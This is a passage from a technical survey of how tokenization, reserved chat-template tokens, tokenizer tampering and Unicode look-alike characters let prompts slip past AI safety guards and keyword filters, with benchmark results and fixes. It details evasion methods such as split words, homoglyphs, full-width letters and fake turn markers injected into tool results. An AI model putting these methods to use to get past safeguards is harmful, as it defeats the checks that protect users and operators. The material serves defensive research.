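Chester (2025) examined the modified tokenizer in *Tokenization Confusion*, which appeared six days before the TokenBreak paper. The tokenizer applies NFKC normalization and deletes every space before splitting the text, so "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". The Unigram step then has to find the words again from the probabilities of the pieces. This handles a space inside a word, because "lot tery" and "lottery" become the same string.

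The deletion also removes the spaces that belong there. "No table" and "notable" become identical, and the tokenizer can join the end of one word to the start of the next. In one stretch of unedited text, Chester found that the tokenizer had split "and refuse" into "andre" and "fuse", and "in any" into "ina" and "ny". The guard still classified that prompt correctly because the most important words had survived.

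Chester found other wordings in which neighbouring words merged and the guard lost the tokens its verdict mainly depended on. The guard gave one such prompt an 82% chance of being safe. Qwen 2.5, whose BPE tokenizer keeps track of spaces, began following the instruction in the same prompt.

Chester also found a simpler failure, in which the guard rated one attack prompt 99.7% likely to be malicious but a shorter version with some words broken up 98.9% likely to be safe.

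The merged words are a problem with Meta's normalization more than with Unigram, since a Unigram tokenizer that kept its spaces would not join words this way. The broken words are a more general problem. "Slottery" still contains all of "lottery", so a tokenizer can find it, but when something is inserted inside the word, no way of splitting the text can recover it. Unigram models resisted the edits that Schulz and colleagues tried, but this does not show that they resist altered words in general.

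Chester's evidence is a handful of prompts, so it gives no failure rate. Chester also points out that a prompt that gets past the guard still fails unless the main model understands it, and offers no reliable method for writing prompts that meet both conditions.

### Training on altered text

A developer can also keep the guard's tokenizer and train the guard on altered words. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned two small classifiers, DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT with a WordPiece tokenizer) and DeBERTa-v3 (which uses Unigram), on the same 27,093 prompts, some of which contained altered characters. They then tested both classifiers and several ready-made guards on 405 new attack prompts with number-for-letter substitutions, look-alike letters or invisible characters.

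The table shows the share of those altered attacks that each guard caught and the share of 1,472 harmless prompts that each guard wrongly flagged. The harmless prompts discuss security or are worded like attacks.

| Guard | Tokenizer | Altered attacks caught | False alarms on difficult harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, trained on the benchmark's data | WordPiece | 0.988 | 0.470 |
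| DeBERTa-v3, trained on the benchmark's data | Unigram | 0.987 | 0.383 |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa-v3 detector | Unigram | 0.906 | 0.216 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | BPE | 0.484 | 0.180 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | Unigram | 0.324 | 0.152 |

The WordPiece and Unigram classifiers trained on the same data did equally well, while the three Unigram guards scored from 0.324 to 0.987. Shire and Kim advise against closely comparing the guards they trained with the ready-made ones, because differences between the two groups may reflect each guard's alarm threshold rather than how well it tells attacks from harmless text. Even so, a team that chose a guard by tokenizer family alone could have picked the best or the worst detector in this table.

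Prompt Guard's low score is weak evidence that the altered characters caused its misses. It caught only 36.9% of all the attacks in the benchmark's main test, so it would probably have missed most of the same attacks without the alterations. Llama Guard 3-1B, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe content in general, caught 42.0% of the attacks in the main test and a slightly higher share of the altered ones.

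The two trained classifiers scored high, but they were trained on the same three kinds of alteration used in the test, so their scores do not show how they would perform on a new kind. The test also did not include edits like the extra letter in "slottery".

False alarms are the main drawback. Both trained classifiers blocked more than a third of the difficult harmless prompts. Shire and Kim also examined a simpler word-counting classifier, whose workings they could inspect, and found that it relied on words such as "disregard" and "hidden", which are common in harmless discussions of security. A guard that depends on a few telling words can therefore miss an attack that changes those words and block a harmless message that contains them.

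False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one message in a thousand were an attack, only 7% of DeBERTa-v3's alarms and 4% of DistilBERT's would be correct.

In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, the related method of training on varied splits of correctly spelled text also helped OLMo-2-7B refuse misspelled harmful requests. However, OLMo-2-7B is a main model, and a guard a hundredth of its size has much less knowledge of the language.

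Steger and colleagues give this kind of training some theoretical support, with an upper bound on the risk that a limited change to the tokens will flip a classifier's output. The bound applies to the part of the model after the tokenizer, so it does not limit how many tokens a single changed letter can alter, which is the source of the problem with "slottery".

### Counting characters per token

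Unusual splitting can itself be a warning sign. A BPE vocabulary contains long pieces only for strings that were common in its training data, so encoded text breaks into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this to detect encoded prompts. It divides the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens and flags the message if the result falls below a threshold.

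In one example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold is 2.92 characters per token for this tokenizer and between 2.69 and 2.81 for the Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 tokenizers.

The researchers tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each, including base64, reversed text and number-for-letter substitution. It distinguished encoded from ordinary text with at least 99.1% accuracy for every encoding and tokenizer. They seem to have set the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result, but encoded and ordinary prompts score so differently that this probably had little effect. The filter adds almost no computation,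 since the main model has to tokenize the message anyway.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the filter would flag them as encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by adding GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits the characters of these scripts into separate bytes. A Chinese greeting of three characters takes six GPT-2 tokens. Decoding each token separately gives at least one symbol per token, so the decoded pieces contain more characters in total than the original text, whereas in English the totals are equal. This comparison identifies the script and prevents false alarms, but the researchers did not study encoded text in Chinese or Arabic, so how well the filter detects it is unknown.

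A message can also hide a short encoded passage in ordinary prose, which raises the average ratio. To catch such passages, the researchers compute the ratio over a small moving window, five tokens long in their example. They report that the method works on texts as short as about three tokens. A small window risks false positives, because surnames, product codes and web addresses also break into short tokens, and a long message contains many windows that the filter could flag.

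Zychlinski and Kainan did not test single-letter edits. If an extra letter split one word of the 613-character passage into two tokens, the average would fall only from 4.79 to 4.76 characters per token. Even a window containing only "slottery", tokenized as slot + tery, would average four characters per token, well above all four thresholds.

A filter can instead look for individual words that split into unusually many tokens for their length. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this on mathematics and reading questions with typing errors. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.70–0.75. Adding two other signals, a word's rarity and how improbable it was under a small language model, raised the score to 0.77–0.81.

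That is useful for finding typing errors but poor for blocking messages. The researchers built two repairs that would have rewritten every flagged word, but rejected them because the detector's false-repair rate was 22–25%. A spelling corrector limited to known words restored 67.0% of the damaged words. A guard could check both the original and the corrected text, but this would require a second pass and some names would be wrongly corrected.

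### Sharing the main model's tokenizer

Giving the guard the same tokenizer as the main model might seem to remove the problems caused by tokenizer mismatches, because both would receive the same tokens for the same text. A developer can do this by building the guard from the same model family as the main model, as Meta did when it based Llama Guard on Llama 2 and Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3.

Wei, Liu and Erichson (*Emoji Attack*, 2025) tested both of these guards, along with ShieldLM and WildGuard. All four are judge models, which are language models that rate the safety of a text, usually another model's reply. The researchers gave them 402 offensive phrases, mostly two or three words long, first as written and then with the words split in two by a space. The splits lowered the rate of unsafe verdicts by 12% on average.

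Wei and colleagues call this token segmentation bias. Splitting a word changes its tokens, which changes the numerical representation of the phrase, and the judge no longer classifies the phrase as harmful. Consistent with this, Llama Guard was less likely to label a phrase unsafe when the split had changed its representation more. Phrases of two or three words offer little context for recovering a damaged word, so splitting alone may have less effect in a long message.

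Sharing a tokenizer does not make a guard reliable, because the guard and the main model are trained differently and can still draw different conclusions from the same tokens. Wei and colleagues did not compare guards that share the main model's tokenizer with guards that do not, so their results do not show whether sharing helps.

Sharing a tokenizer also has practical drawbacks. A guard built on the smallest model in the main model's family would often have a billion parameters or more. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 has 22 million and, by Meta's measurements, takes 19.3 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor. A guard that shares the tokenizer also has to change when the developer moves to a main model with a new vocabulary, as happened between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

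There is also a case for using different tokenizers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that runs a second guard beside the first and treats disagreement between their scores as a sign of attack. Attacks tailored to one guard often failed against a guard from another model family. The paper suggests tokenizers may be part of the reason. Llama Guard's tokenizer split 100 random DeBERTa token sequences into 1.73 times as many tokens on average, so changing one DeBERTa token can shift several token boundaries for Llama Guard.

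They did not test that explanation, and random sequences probably split less cleanly than ordinary prose. An attacker who knows about both guards can also try to fool them at the same time. Such an attack stalled in the hardest case the researchers examined, but they attribute this to the search method used and do not claim that every attacker would fail. A team could combine the two policies by using one guard that shares the main model's tokenizer and another that does not.

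### Tokenizer or size

HiddenLayer attributes these failures to the tokenizer, while Chester emphasizes model size more. Chester argues that a model with 86 million parameters has little chance of interpreting broken tokens, whereas a model as large as OpenAI's o3 can easily reconstruct the prompt. Most comparisons cannot separate the two explanations, because a small guard and a large model differ in size, tokenizer and training.

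The best evidence that the tokenizer contributes to these misses comes from tests that changed the tokens but not the guard. In the TokenBreak tests, the Unigram pass stopped about three-fifths of the successful edits without changing the classifiers' size or training them further. Geh and colleagues kept the text the same as well, and Llama Guard missed more harmful requests when their tokenization changed. TokenBreak's comparison between Unigram and the other tokenizers is weaker evidence, because the tokenizer depends on the model family, and the families also differ in design and pre-training.

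Model size also matters, at least for understanding damaged text. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested language models on problems with extra characters inserted in the text. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were consistently more robust. But under one type of noise, Llama3.1-70B answered only 10.0% correctly, against 43.4% for Qwen3-30B, which is less than half the size. Something other than size, perhaps the training data or the tokenizer, mattered more in that comparison.

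Wei and colleagues inserted emoji in the words of replies and tested ten judge models on them, including large ones such as GPT-4 and versions of Gemini and Claude. All ten became less likely to call harmful text unsafe. Emoji carry their own meaning, so this result does not isolate the tokenizer's effect. *SelfGrader* (2026) repeated the emoji test on seven benchmarks and again found Llama Guard unstable. The study's own guard, which uses a language model's raw scores for the next token instead of a written verdict, detected unsafe replies slightly better with the emoji than without. This suggests that how a guard reaches its verdict can matter too.

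Training may matter more than either tokenizer or size. DistilBERT is small and uses one of the tokenizers that failed in the TokenBreak tests, yet it caught 98.8% of Shire and Kim's altered attacks after training on similar ones. The most likely explanation is that the tokenizer determines which edits break up a word that signals an attack, while size and training determine whether the guard can still detect the attack.

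Researchers could test this directly by training guards of several sizes on the same data, once with each type of tokenizer, and giving them all the same altered messages. If the gap between tokenizers closed as the guards grew, using a larger guard would fix the problem. Otherwise, developers would have to treat the choice of tokenizer as a safety decision at every size.

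## Ordinary text read as a reserved token

A web page or an email can contain text that spells out one of a model's control markers. A keyword filter processes the marker as ordinary letters and punctuation, but the tokenizer may convert it into a reserved token, which has a control function such as marking the start of a user's turn. If the token marks a user's turn, the model may follow the next sentence as if the user had typed it.

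### From messages to one token sequence

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, such as system (the developer's instructions), user or assistant. A language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, so the program has to flatten the list. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models come with a template that does this by placing markers around the messages. The markers vary even between models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One marks the start and end of each user message, while another labels every message with its role.

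Agents, which are models that use tools such as web search, often have an additional role for tool results. A tool result may contain text written by a stranger, and the markers are the only formal sign of where that text ends.

Many programs write the whole conversation, including the template's markers, as one string and then tokenize it. According to the documentation of llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, nothing in such a string distinguishes the template's markers from those that arrived inside a message.

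### One marker, two encodings

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a tutorial on chat templates, and the tutorial quotes the marker that opens the assistant's turn in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The program puts the tutorial in the user's message and adds the template's markers around the message.

If the tokenizer parses reserved strings, it first searches the text for entries in a table of added tokens and replaces each match with its ID. It then splits only the remaining text into subwords. The quoted marker becomes the single ID 32001, just like the template's own marker, so the model receives a signal halfway through the tutorial that its reply has begun.

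If parsing of reserved tokens is turned off, the tokenizer splits the quoted marker into six ordinary tokens, 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) prints both encodings and relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command.

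Turning parsing off for the whole string would also split the template's markers, so the model would lose its real boundaries. The program needs parsing on for the template and off for the messages, but it can't do this once it has merged them into one string without recording which part came from where.

### Library defaults

*Tokenizer* lists the split_special_tokens option in Hugging Face's tokenizers as off by default. A marker in a message therefore becomes a reserved token unless the developer enables the option. The llama.cpp server's tokenize request also turns markers into reserved tokens by default, according to a copy of its code on GitLink.

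OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error by default when text contains a reserved token's marker, according to a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. Comments in MaxText, a library for training models, describe two ways to avoid the error. Passing an empty `disallowed_special` list encodes markers as plain text, and setting `allowed_special` to "all" encodes them as reserved tokens.

| Software | Marker in the text, by default | Setting for plain text |
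|---|---|---|
| tiktoken | Error | disallowed_special=() |
| Hugging Face tokenizers | Reserved token | split_special_tokens=True (incomplete) |
| llama.cpp server, tokenize request | Reserved token | parse_special=false |

The defaults of Hugging Face and llama.cpp are unsafe for untrusted text. The tiktoken default is safe but also rejects harmless text. In *Disallowed special token found*, the programmer krzysztop reports being unable to use a coding assistant on a repository for learning about language models because its files quoted special tokens. A developer who sets allowed_special to "all" to remove this error creates the vulnerability that the check was meant to prevent.

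Whether ordinary text becomes a reserved token also depends on the server software. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, placed six markers in user messages and tool results on version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models. All six reached the model as reserved tokens. Such a token can do damage even if the model ignores it. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* describes a vLLM flaw triggered by a text prompt that spelled out the placeholder for an image when none was attached. The server looked for the missing image data and could crash. Version 0.20.0 fixed the flaw.

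### What the Hugging Face option misses

Turning on split_special_tokens does not fully solve the problem, because it affects only tokens that the model's configuration declares "special". Many developers register the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as ordinary added tokens, which the option leaves intact.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 tokenizers from the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. By default, all of them converted some marker in a user's message into a reserved token, and 56.6% still did so with the option meant to prevent this turned on. With the option on, the rate was 84.7% for the 59 Qwen tokenizers and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. In a similar count, Zhan and colleagues found that 255 of 400 chat models had tool or reasoning markers that the option did not cover.

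Yang and colleagues found that 99.6% of the tokenizers also converted markers to reserved tokens when the text passed through Hugging Face's chat template function, which Willison had hoped would handle them correctly.

### Encoding messages separately

The fix is to encode untrusted text with a tokenizer that cannot produce reserved tokens, and to insert the template's markers directly as IDs. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes this design. The program starts with the ID that opens a user's turn, adds the encoded message and then adds the ID that closes the turn. The markers never exist as text, so a user cannot type one. Code in PyTorch's documentation does the same on a smaller scale, encoding text with no reserved strings allowed and then adding the start and end tokens by ID.

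Yang and colleagues require that E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker can write, where E is the encoder for messages and C is the set of reserved IDs that the template uses. They meet this requirement by copying the tokenizer and emptying the copy's table of added tokens. The copy encodes all the text between the template's markers, and the program writes the markers as IDs. On prompts without an attack, this produced the same tokens as the standard method.

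Removing the table is not always enough. In Kimi-K2, the IDs of five tool markers lie inside the base vocabulary, so the subword step could produce them even without the table. Zhan and colleagues therefore use an encoder that excludes those IDs and splits the text another way.

They also warn against calling the tokenizer's BPE component directly. This bypasses the table, but it also skips the steps that prepare text for BPE, so it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A developer who tested it only on the markers, which are usually plain ASCII, would conclude that it worked.

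The llama.cpp template engine instead labels each piece of the string as template or input, so the server can decide later which pieces to parse for reserved tokens. If a template builds a marker from part of a message, such as its role name, the engine treats the result as input and the marker stops working. A space that the template adds before a message also becomes a separate token, so the result can differ from the canonical tokenization.

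With any of these designs, the program should check the finished token sequence for reserved IDs inside user content and stop the request if it finds one. Searching the decoded text cannot replace this check, because a reserved token and the same marker encoded as ordinary text decode to the same characters. Later components must not decode the prompt and tokenize it again as a single string, since that would turn harmless quoted markers into reserved tokens.

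The encoder that Zhan and colleagues built changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool results, so it has little effect on normal use. It does not protect against a caller who can submit token IDs directly.

### Deleting the markers

Some developers instead delete marker strings from messages before tokenizing them. Deleting a string can create a new copy of it. If a filter deletes "cat" once from "cacatt", the remaining letters join to form "cat". Repeating the deletion until nothing changes solves this problem, but the filter also needs a complete list of the model's markers and must run after any step that normalizes the text.

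Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered spellings of markers, using changes of case, inserted spaces, invisible characters and Unicode variants. With no defence, 27.3% produced a reserved token. Filters that listed the markers blocked them all, and so did the separate encoder. The listed alterations did not include one marker nested inside another, so the result gives little evidence about markers formed when pieces of text join.

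Filtering also damages legitimate text. In a second test, models had to copy, count or edit markers quoted in a message. They answered 59.9% correctly with the separate encoder, 24.1% when look-alike characters replaced the markers, 23.0% when a placeholder replaced them and 2.2% after the markers were deleted. Without any defence, the models scored only 8.5%, partly because a model that copies a marker may produce the reserved token and end its own reply.

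### How much authority the token carries

Zhan and colleagues measured the effect of the reserved token by keeping the text identical and changing only its encoding. They wrapped an instruction to use a harmful tool in fake turn markers and placed it in tool results. The table shows how often the model called that tool in 400 cases. In the last column, plain words such as "System" replaced the markers.

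| Model | Reserved tokens | Same text, ordinary tokens | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Ordinary tokens make the prompt longer, so the researchers also kept the reserved markers and split unrelated words to add the same number of tokens, which barely changed the results. The gap also appeared in complete multi-step tasks, at 10.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for the larger Qwen3-32B.

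They suggest that models learn the signal during chat training, when reserved markers appear only at real boundaries. In all three pairs they compared, the chat-trained model responded more strongly to reserved markers than its base model did. Qwen3-8B seems to recognise a fake turn by reasoning about the text. When the markers were ordinary tokens and the model's reasoning was switched off, the attack succeeded in only 35.8% of cases.

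Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect at first. Averaged over five models, a fake user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved tokens and 92.8% of the time with the same text as ordinary tokens. But the injected instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time with no markers, so reserved tokens could add little. When the researchers told the models to treat the user's message as data, the bare instruction worked on Llama-3.1-8B only 4.1% of the time, while fake turns worked 98.3% of the time with reserved tokens and 50.0% with ordinary tokens. The repair therefore helps most in a system that already defends its prompt.

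This repair can also make attacks more successful. Fake system turns succeeded more often as ordinary text (68.0%) than as reserved tokens (46.9%), so a developer should test the repair on the model in question.

Plain-text imitations remain a problem for current commercial models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put imitation markers and a message written in a user's style into tool results. Claude Opus 5 carried out the malicious tasks about as often as when the real user requested them (29.7% versus 28.6%). For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 22.0% and 34.8%. The researchers let all injected text through unaltered, whereas some real tools would filter or escape it.

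*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models' internal representation of who is speaking tracks writing style more than role tags, even though a model could identify the speaker by finding the latest reserved token and reading the role after it. Edelman and colleagues found that models differ in how much they rely on style and on apparent structure. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitated style did not stop attacks that imitated the role markers.

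Edelman and colleagues propose detecting the confusion inside the model by training a probe to identify which role the model assigns to each piece of text. They then flag any tool result that the model represents as coming from the user. The probe separated clean conversations from attacked ones almost perfectly, but using it requires access to the model's activations.

### Tampered tokenizer files

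All these defences depend on the tokenizer's files being correct. The files are plain text, and anyone who can edit them can change which token a word maps to without modifying the model's weights.

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* uses the example of a BERT tokenizer in which "deny" has the ID 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If someone assigns 3499 to both words, a user who types "deny all unauthorized users" sends the model the tokens for "allow all unauthorized users". An edit can also corrupt the output, so that the user reads "allow" when the model correctly produced the token for "deny". A log that stores only text would not show which tokens the model received or produced, so NVIDIA recommends recording token-level activity as well.

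*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) showed that changing one string in the file could alter web addresses, commands and tool calls in a model's output. The method worked with three common model formats. Fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary, so a model derived from a tampered one inherits the change.

A developer can check a tokenizer file for tampering by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with that of a trusted copy. Looking for duplicate entries is unreliable, because genuine vocabularies such as Gemma 2's can contain them and a tampered file may not. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends both hashes and signed files. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) describes Sigstore's model-transparency, an open-source tool that signs the whole model package, including the tokenizer. NVIDIA's model registry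 uses this kind of signing.

The check has to run when the program loads the model, because someone could alter a local copy after the download. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it offers no protection if the publisher signed a tampered tokenizer.

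## Keyword filters and alternative Unicode spellings

A keyword filter compares the code points of a message with those of its listed words, and a single different code point prevents a match. In "pаypal", the second letter is the Cyrillic а (U+0430) instead of the Latin a (U+0061). The two spellings look the same to a reader, but a filter that searches for "paypal" doesn't match the Cyrillic version.

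Language models tolerate much larger changes. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (2025), Zhuo, Ning and colleagues shuffled the letters of nearly every word in a text, and many models still performed well. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models often read a look-alike character as the original, but that most of them failed to recognise one variant of the digit 7. The words that a filter misses but the main model can still read therefore differ from model to model.

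### How the spellings differ

The Unicode Consortium defines some alternative spellings as canonically equivalent, meaning that they should always look and behave the same. For example, é can be written as one code point or two, and the marks on a q with one dot above and one below can come in either order. Converting text to NFC removes these differences and takes little compute, because most text is already in NFC and a program can confirm this quickly.

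Full-width letters are wide versions of the Latin alphabet for use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters. They are only "compatibility equivalent" to ordinary letters, meaning that they represent the same letters but may look different. NFKC converts them to ordinary letters, while NFC leaves them unchanged. The same applies to the ornate letters that Unicode includes for mathematics, so NFKC turns the Fraktur 𝔗 (U+1D517) into a plain T.

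Unicode treats look-alike letters from different scripts, such as the Cyrillic а and the Latin a, as distinct characters, and merging them would corrupt Russian text. *Stringalign* (2026) points out that no normalization form gives such characters the same code point. To match them, a filter needs a separate table of look-alikes, which Unicode calls confusables.

Combining marks can also turn a listed word into a different string. "Lóttery" is still readable, but NFC and NFKC preserve the accent because ó and o are different letters in many languages. Removing accents takes an additional step, and the AI-text detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) does this by splitting accented letters with NFKD, deleting the marks and recombining what is left with NFC.

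Direction controls are invisible characters that set the direction in which software displays text. Documents that mix Hebrew or Arabic with English sometimes need them. A control can make letters stored as "olleh" appear on screen as "hello". The model still receives the letters in their stored order, though it may infer that they are reversed.

The table shows whether each treatment makes an altered word match the ordinary one. NFKC_Casefold applies NFKC and also removes case differences and normally invisible characters. The skeleton is a Unicode method for comparing confusable strings.

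| Alternative spelling | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as e plus a combining accent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full-width letters | No | Yes | Yes | Only letters in the confusables table |
| Cyrillic а for Latin a | No | No | No | Yes |
| Accent added to a plain letter | No | No | No | No |
| Direction control | No | No | Deletes it, keeps the stored order | Deletes it, uses the display order |
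| Capital letters | No | No | Yes | No |

No single treatment covers every row, so a filter has to combine them. Even a combination misses some changes, such as spaces added between the letters of a word. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that its hate detector caught 54% of the hateful sentences in a test suite but 41% of those with added spaces.

### The confusable skeleton

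The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2025) defines two strings as confusable if and only if they have the same skeleton. To compute a string's skeleton, a program first arranges the code points in the order they would appear on screen. It converts the result to NFD and deletes the characters that normally have no visible form. Then it replaces each remaining character with its prototype from the confusables table and applies NFD again.

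Unicode's confusables.txt table has about 6,565 entries, according to the developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. It maps lookalike characters to a common form, and the resulting string is called a skeleton. The table maps the Cyrillic а to the Latin a, so "paypal" has the same skeleton with either letter. But it also maps the digit 1 to the letter l, and m to the pair "rn", so the skeleton of "modern" is "rnodern". A filter that computes the skeleton of each message and searches it for "modern" will never find the word, even when the user typed it normally. The filter has to convert its listed words to skeletons as well.

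Mapping m to "rn" also causes false alarms, so the implementation that paultendo describes in *confusable detection without nfkc* omits it. That implementation also computes the skeleton before converting text to lowercase, because a capital I resembles an l and a lowercase i does not.

Order matters when a filter uses both NFKC and the table, because they map 31 characters differently. For example, the table maps the long s of old printed books (ſ) to f, which it looks like, while NFKC maps it to s. As a result, "ſale" becomes "sale" if the filter applies NFKC first and "fale" if it applies the table first.

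The Unicode Consortium designed the table to find strings that people could mistake for each other, such as a false domain name and the real one, and says it does not currently aim to collect data on strings that fool a gatekeeper. Text meant to get past a filter only has to be legible, so the table probably omits many usable substitutes. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions. Two components that use different versions may compute different skeletons for the same message, and a developer who stores the skeletons of listed words has to recompute them after each upgrade.

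### Text that changes after the check

A filter can fail by applying the right steps in the wrong order. Unicode has a single code point, U+3392, for the unit ㎒. Suppose a filter is meant to block "mhz" regardless of case, and a user types "5 ㎒". The filter first lowercases the text, which leaves ㎒ unchanged. It then applies NFKC, which turns the symbol into the three letters "MHz". The search for "mhz" finds no match because NFKC introduced capitals after the lowercasing step.

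The Unicode Consortium avoids this in its definition of caseless matching by folding capitals a second time after the compatibility step:

NFKD(toCasefold(NFKD(toCasefold(NFD(X)))))

Two strings match if this expression gives the same result for both. NFKC_Casefold has the repeated folding built into its table, so developers who use it do not need to arrange the steps themselves.

The steps can also belong to different components. Suppose a filter lists "lottery" and a message contains the word in full-width letters. The filter compares the full-width l (U+FF4C) with the ordinary l (U+006C), finds no match and passes the message. A later component applies NFKC, as the tokenizer of Llama Prompt Guard 2 does, and produces the ordinary word after the only check for it has run. If the log stores the original message, a reviewer who searches it for "lottery" will not find the word either.

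If a component receives normalized text, a filter protects it only if the filter checked that normalized text. The original text passing the check doesn't show that the normalized version would pass. The simplest fix is to normalize the text once, when it enters the system, and give every component the result. This works because normalization is idempotent, so a later component that applies the same normalization form again won't change the text.

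Case folding may leave a normalized string no longer in its normalization form, and the Unicode Consortium warns that joining normalized strings can do the same. If one piece of a prompt ends in "a" and the next starts with a combining circumflex, each piece is in NFC, but the joined text is not, because NFC would write the single character â. A template that inserts checked pieces into a prompt can therefore create a letter that was never checked.

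Encoded text causes the same problem. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner caught instructions containing Cyrillic or Greek look-alikes, full-width letters or HTML character codes, but missed those in base64 or in the percent codes used in web addresses. For text encoded in several layers, the paper proposes decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the result at every level, but it did not test such text.

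Length checks also depend on whether they run before or after normalization, because a message that met a size limit beforehand may exceed it afterwards. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, a single Arabic code point, U+FDFA, expands to 18 code points under NFKC.

### Evasion rates

Guard classifiers have a similar weakness, since an unfamiliar character changes the tokens they receive. Hackett, Birch and colleagues measured this weakness in six guards, one of them Microsoft's commercial Azure Prompt Shield, in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025). They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training) in 12 ways, including full-width letters, look-alike characters, added accents and invisible characters.

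The table shows the share of attacks that each guard labelled benign before the alterations, and the average share across the alterations. Dashes mark combinations that the researchers did not test.

| Guard | Injections, unaltered | Injections, altered | Jailbreaks, unaltered | Jailbreaks, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 10.3% | 60.2% |
| Meta Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.2% | 70.4% | 0% | 73.1% |
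| Vijil Prompt Injection | 0.9% | 88.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Protect AI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | – | – |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guard | – | – | 12.8% | 72.5% |

Prompt Guard and Vijil's detector caught nearly everything before the alterations, so their failures come almost entirely from the changed characters. Protect AI v1 already missed most unaltered injections, and the alterations raised its miss rate by only about 16 percentage points. The injection columns are not exactly comparable, because the unaltered figures match a larger set of 650 prompts from which the researchers chose the 476.

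Protect AI built both versions of its injection detector on the same base model, DeBERTa-v3, but the second missed far fewer altered injections, so the improvement probably came from training. Most of the injections the second version still missed were text hidden in invisible characters.

Full-width letters, look-alikes, added accents, underlining marks and zero-width characters each succeeded in 44–76% of cases on average. NFKC_Casefold would have converted the full-width letters to ordinary ones and deleted the zero-width characters, so applying this routine step before the guard could have prevented part of the evasion. Reversed text succeeded more often, in 78.7% of injections and 99.2% of jailbreaks, and no normalization form undoes it. Randomly deleting letters was the least effective change, succeeding in 26.8% and 8.0% of cases respectively.

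These rates are for the guards alone rather than complete systems, and Hackett and colleagues call for more rigorous tests of how well the altered prompts work on the main model. They told the vendors about the weaknesses before publishing, so current versions may perform differently.

Newer experiments show how much the choice of character normalization matters. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, replaced letters in machine-written text with look-alikes and ran the text through an AI-writing detector. When a fifth of the characters were replaced, 41% of the samples escaped detection. NFKC left that rate unchanged, while a table that mapped common look-alikes to Latin letters cut it to 2%. NFKC does convert full-width letters, so a team that tested it only on those would have missed this failure.

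Creanga and Dinu also tried a detector that first extracts the verbs from a text. When the text contained more look-alike characters, about 70% of the extracted verbs changed, but the program kept running without an error. A damaged input can therefore pass through several stages unnoticed.

Altered characters can also cause detectors to flag human writing as machine-generated. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), inserting zero-width characters made one detector misclassify 98.5% of human-written texts this way. Cleaning the text returned this rate to 1.0%. The cleaning step deleted zero-width characters, mapped 47 look-alike characters to the letters they resemble, and applied NFKC normalization. It restored 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters to their exact original bytes. The other 3% differed because NFKC also changed characters from the original text.

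Both studies tested detectors of AI writing, which rely on subtle statistics of the text, so the exact rates may not apply to a safety guard. NFKC would still have the same effect on a Cyrillic letter, because the Unicode standard specifies that effect.

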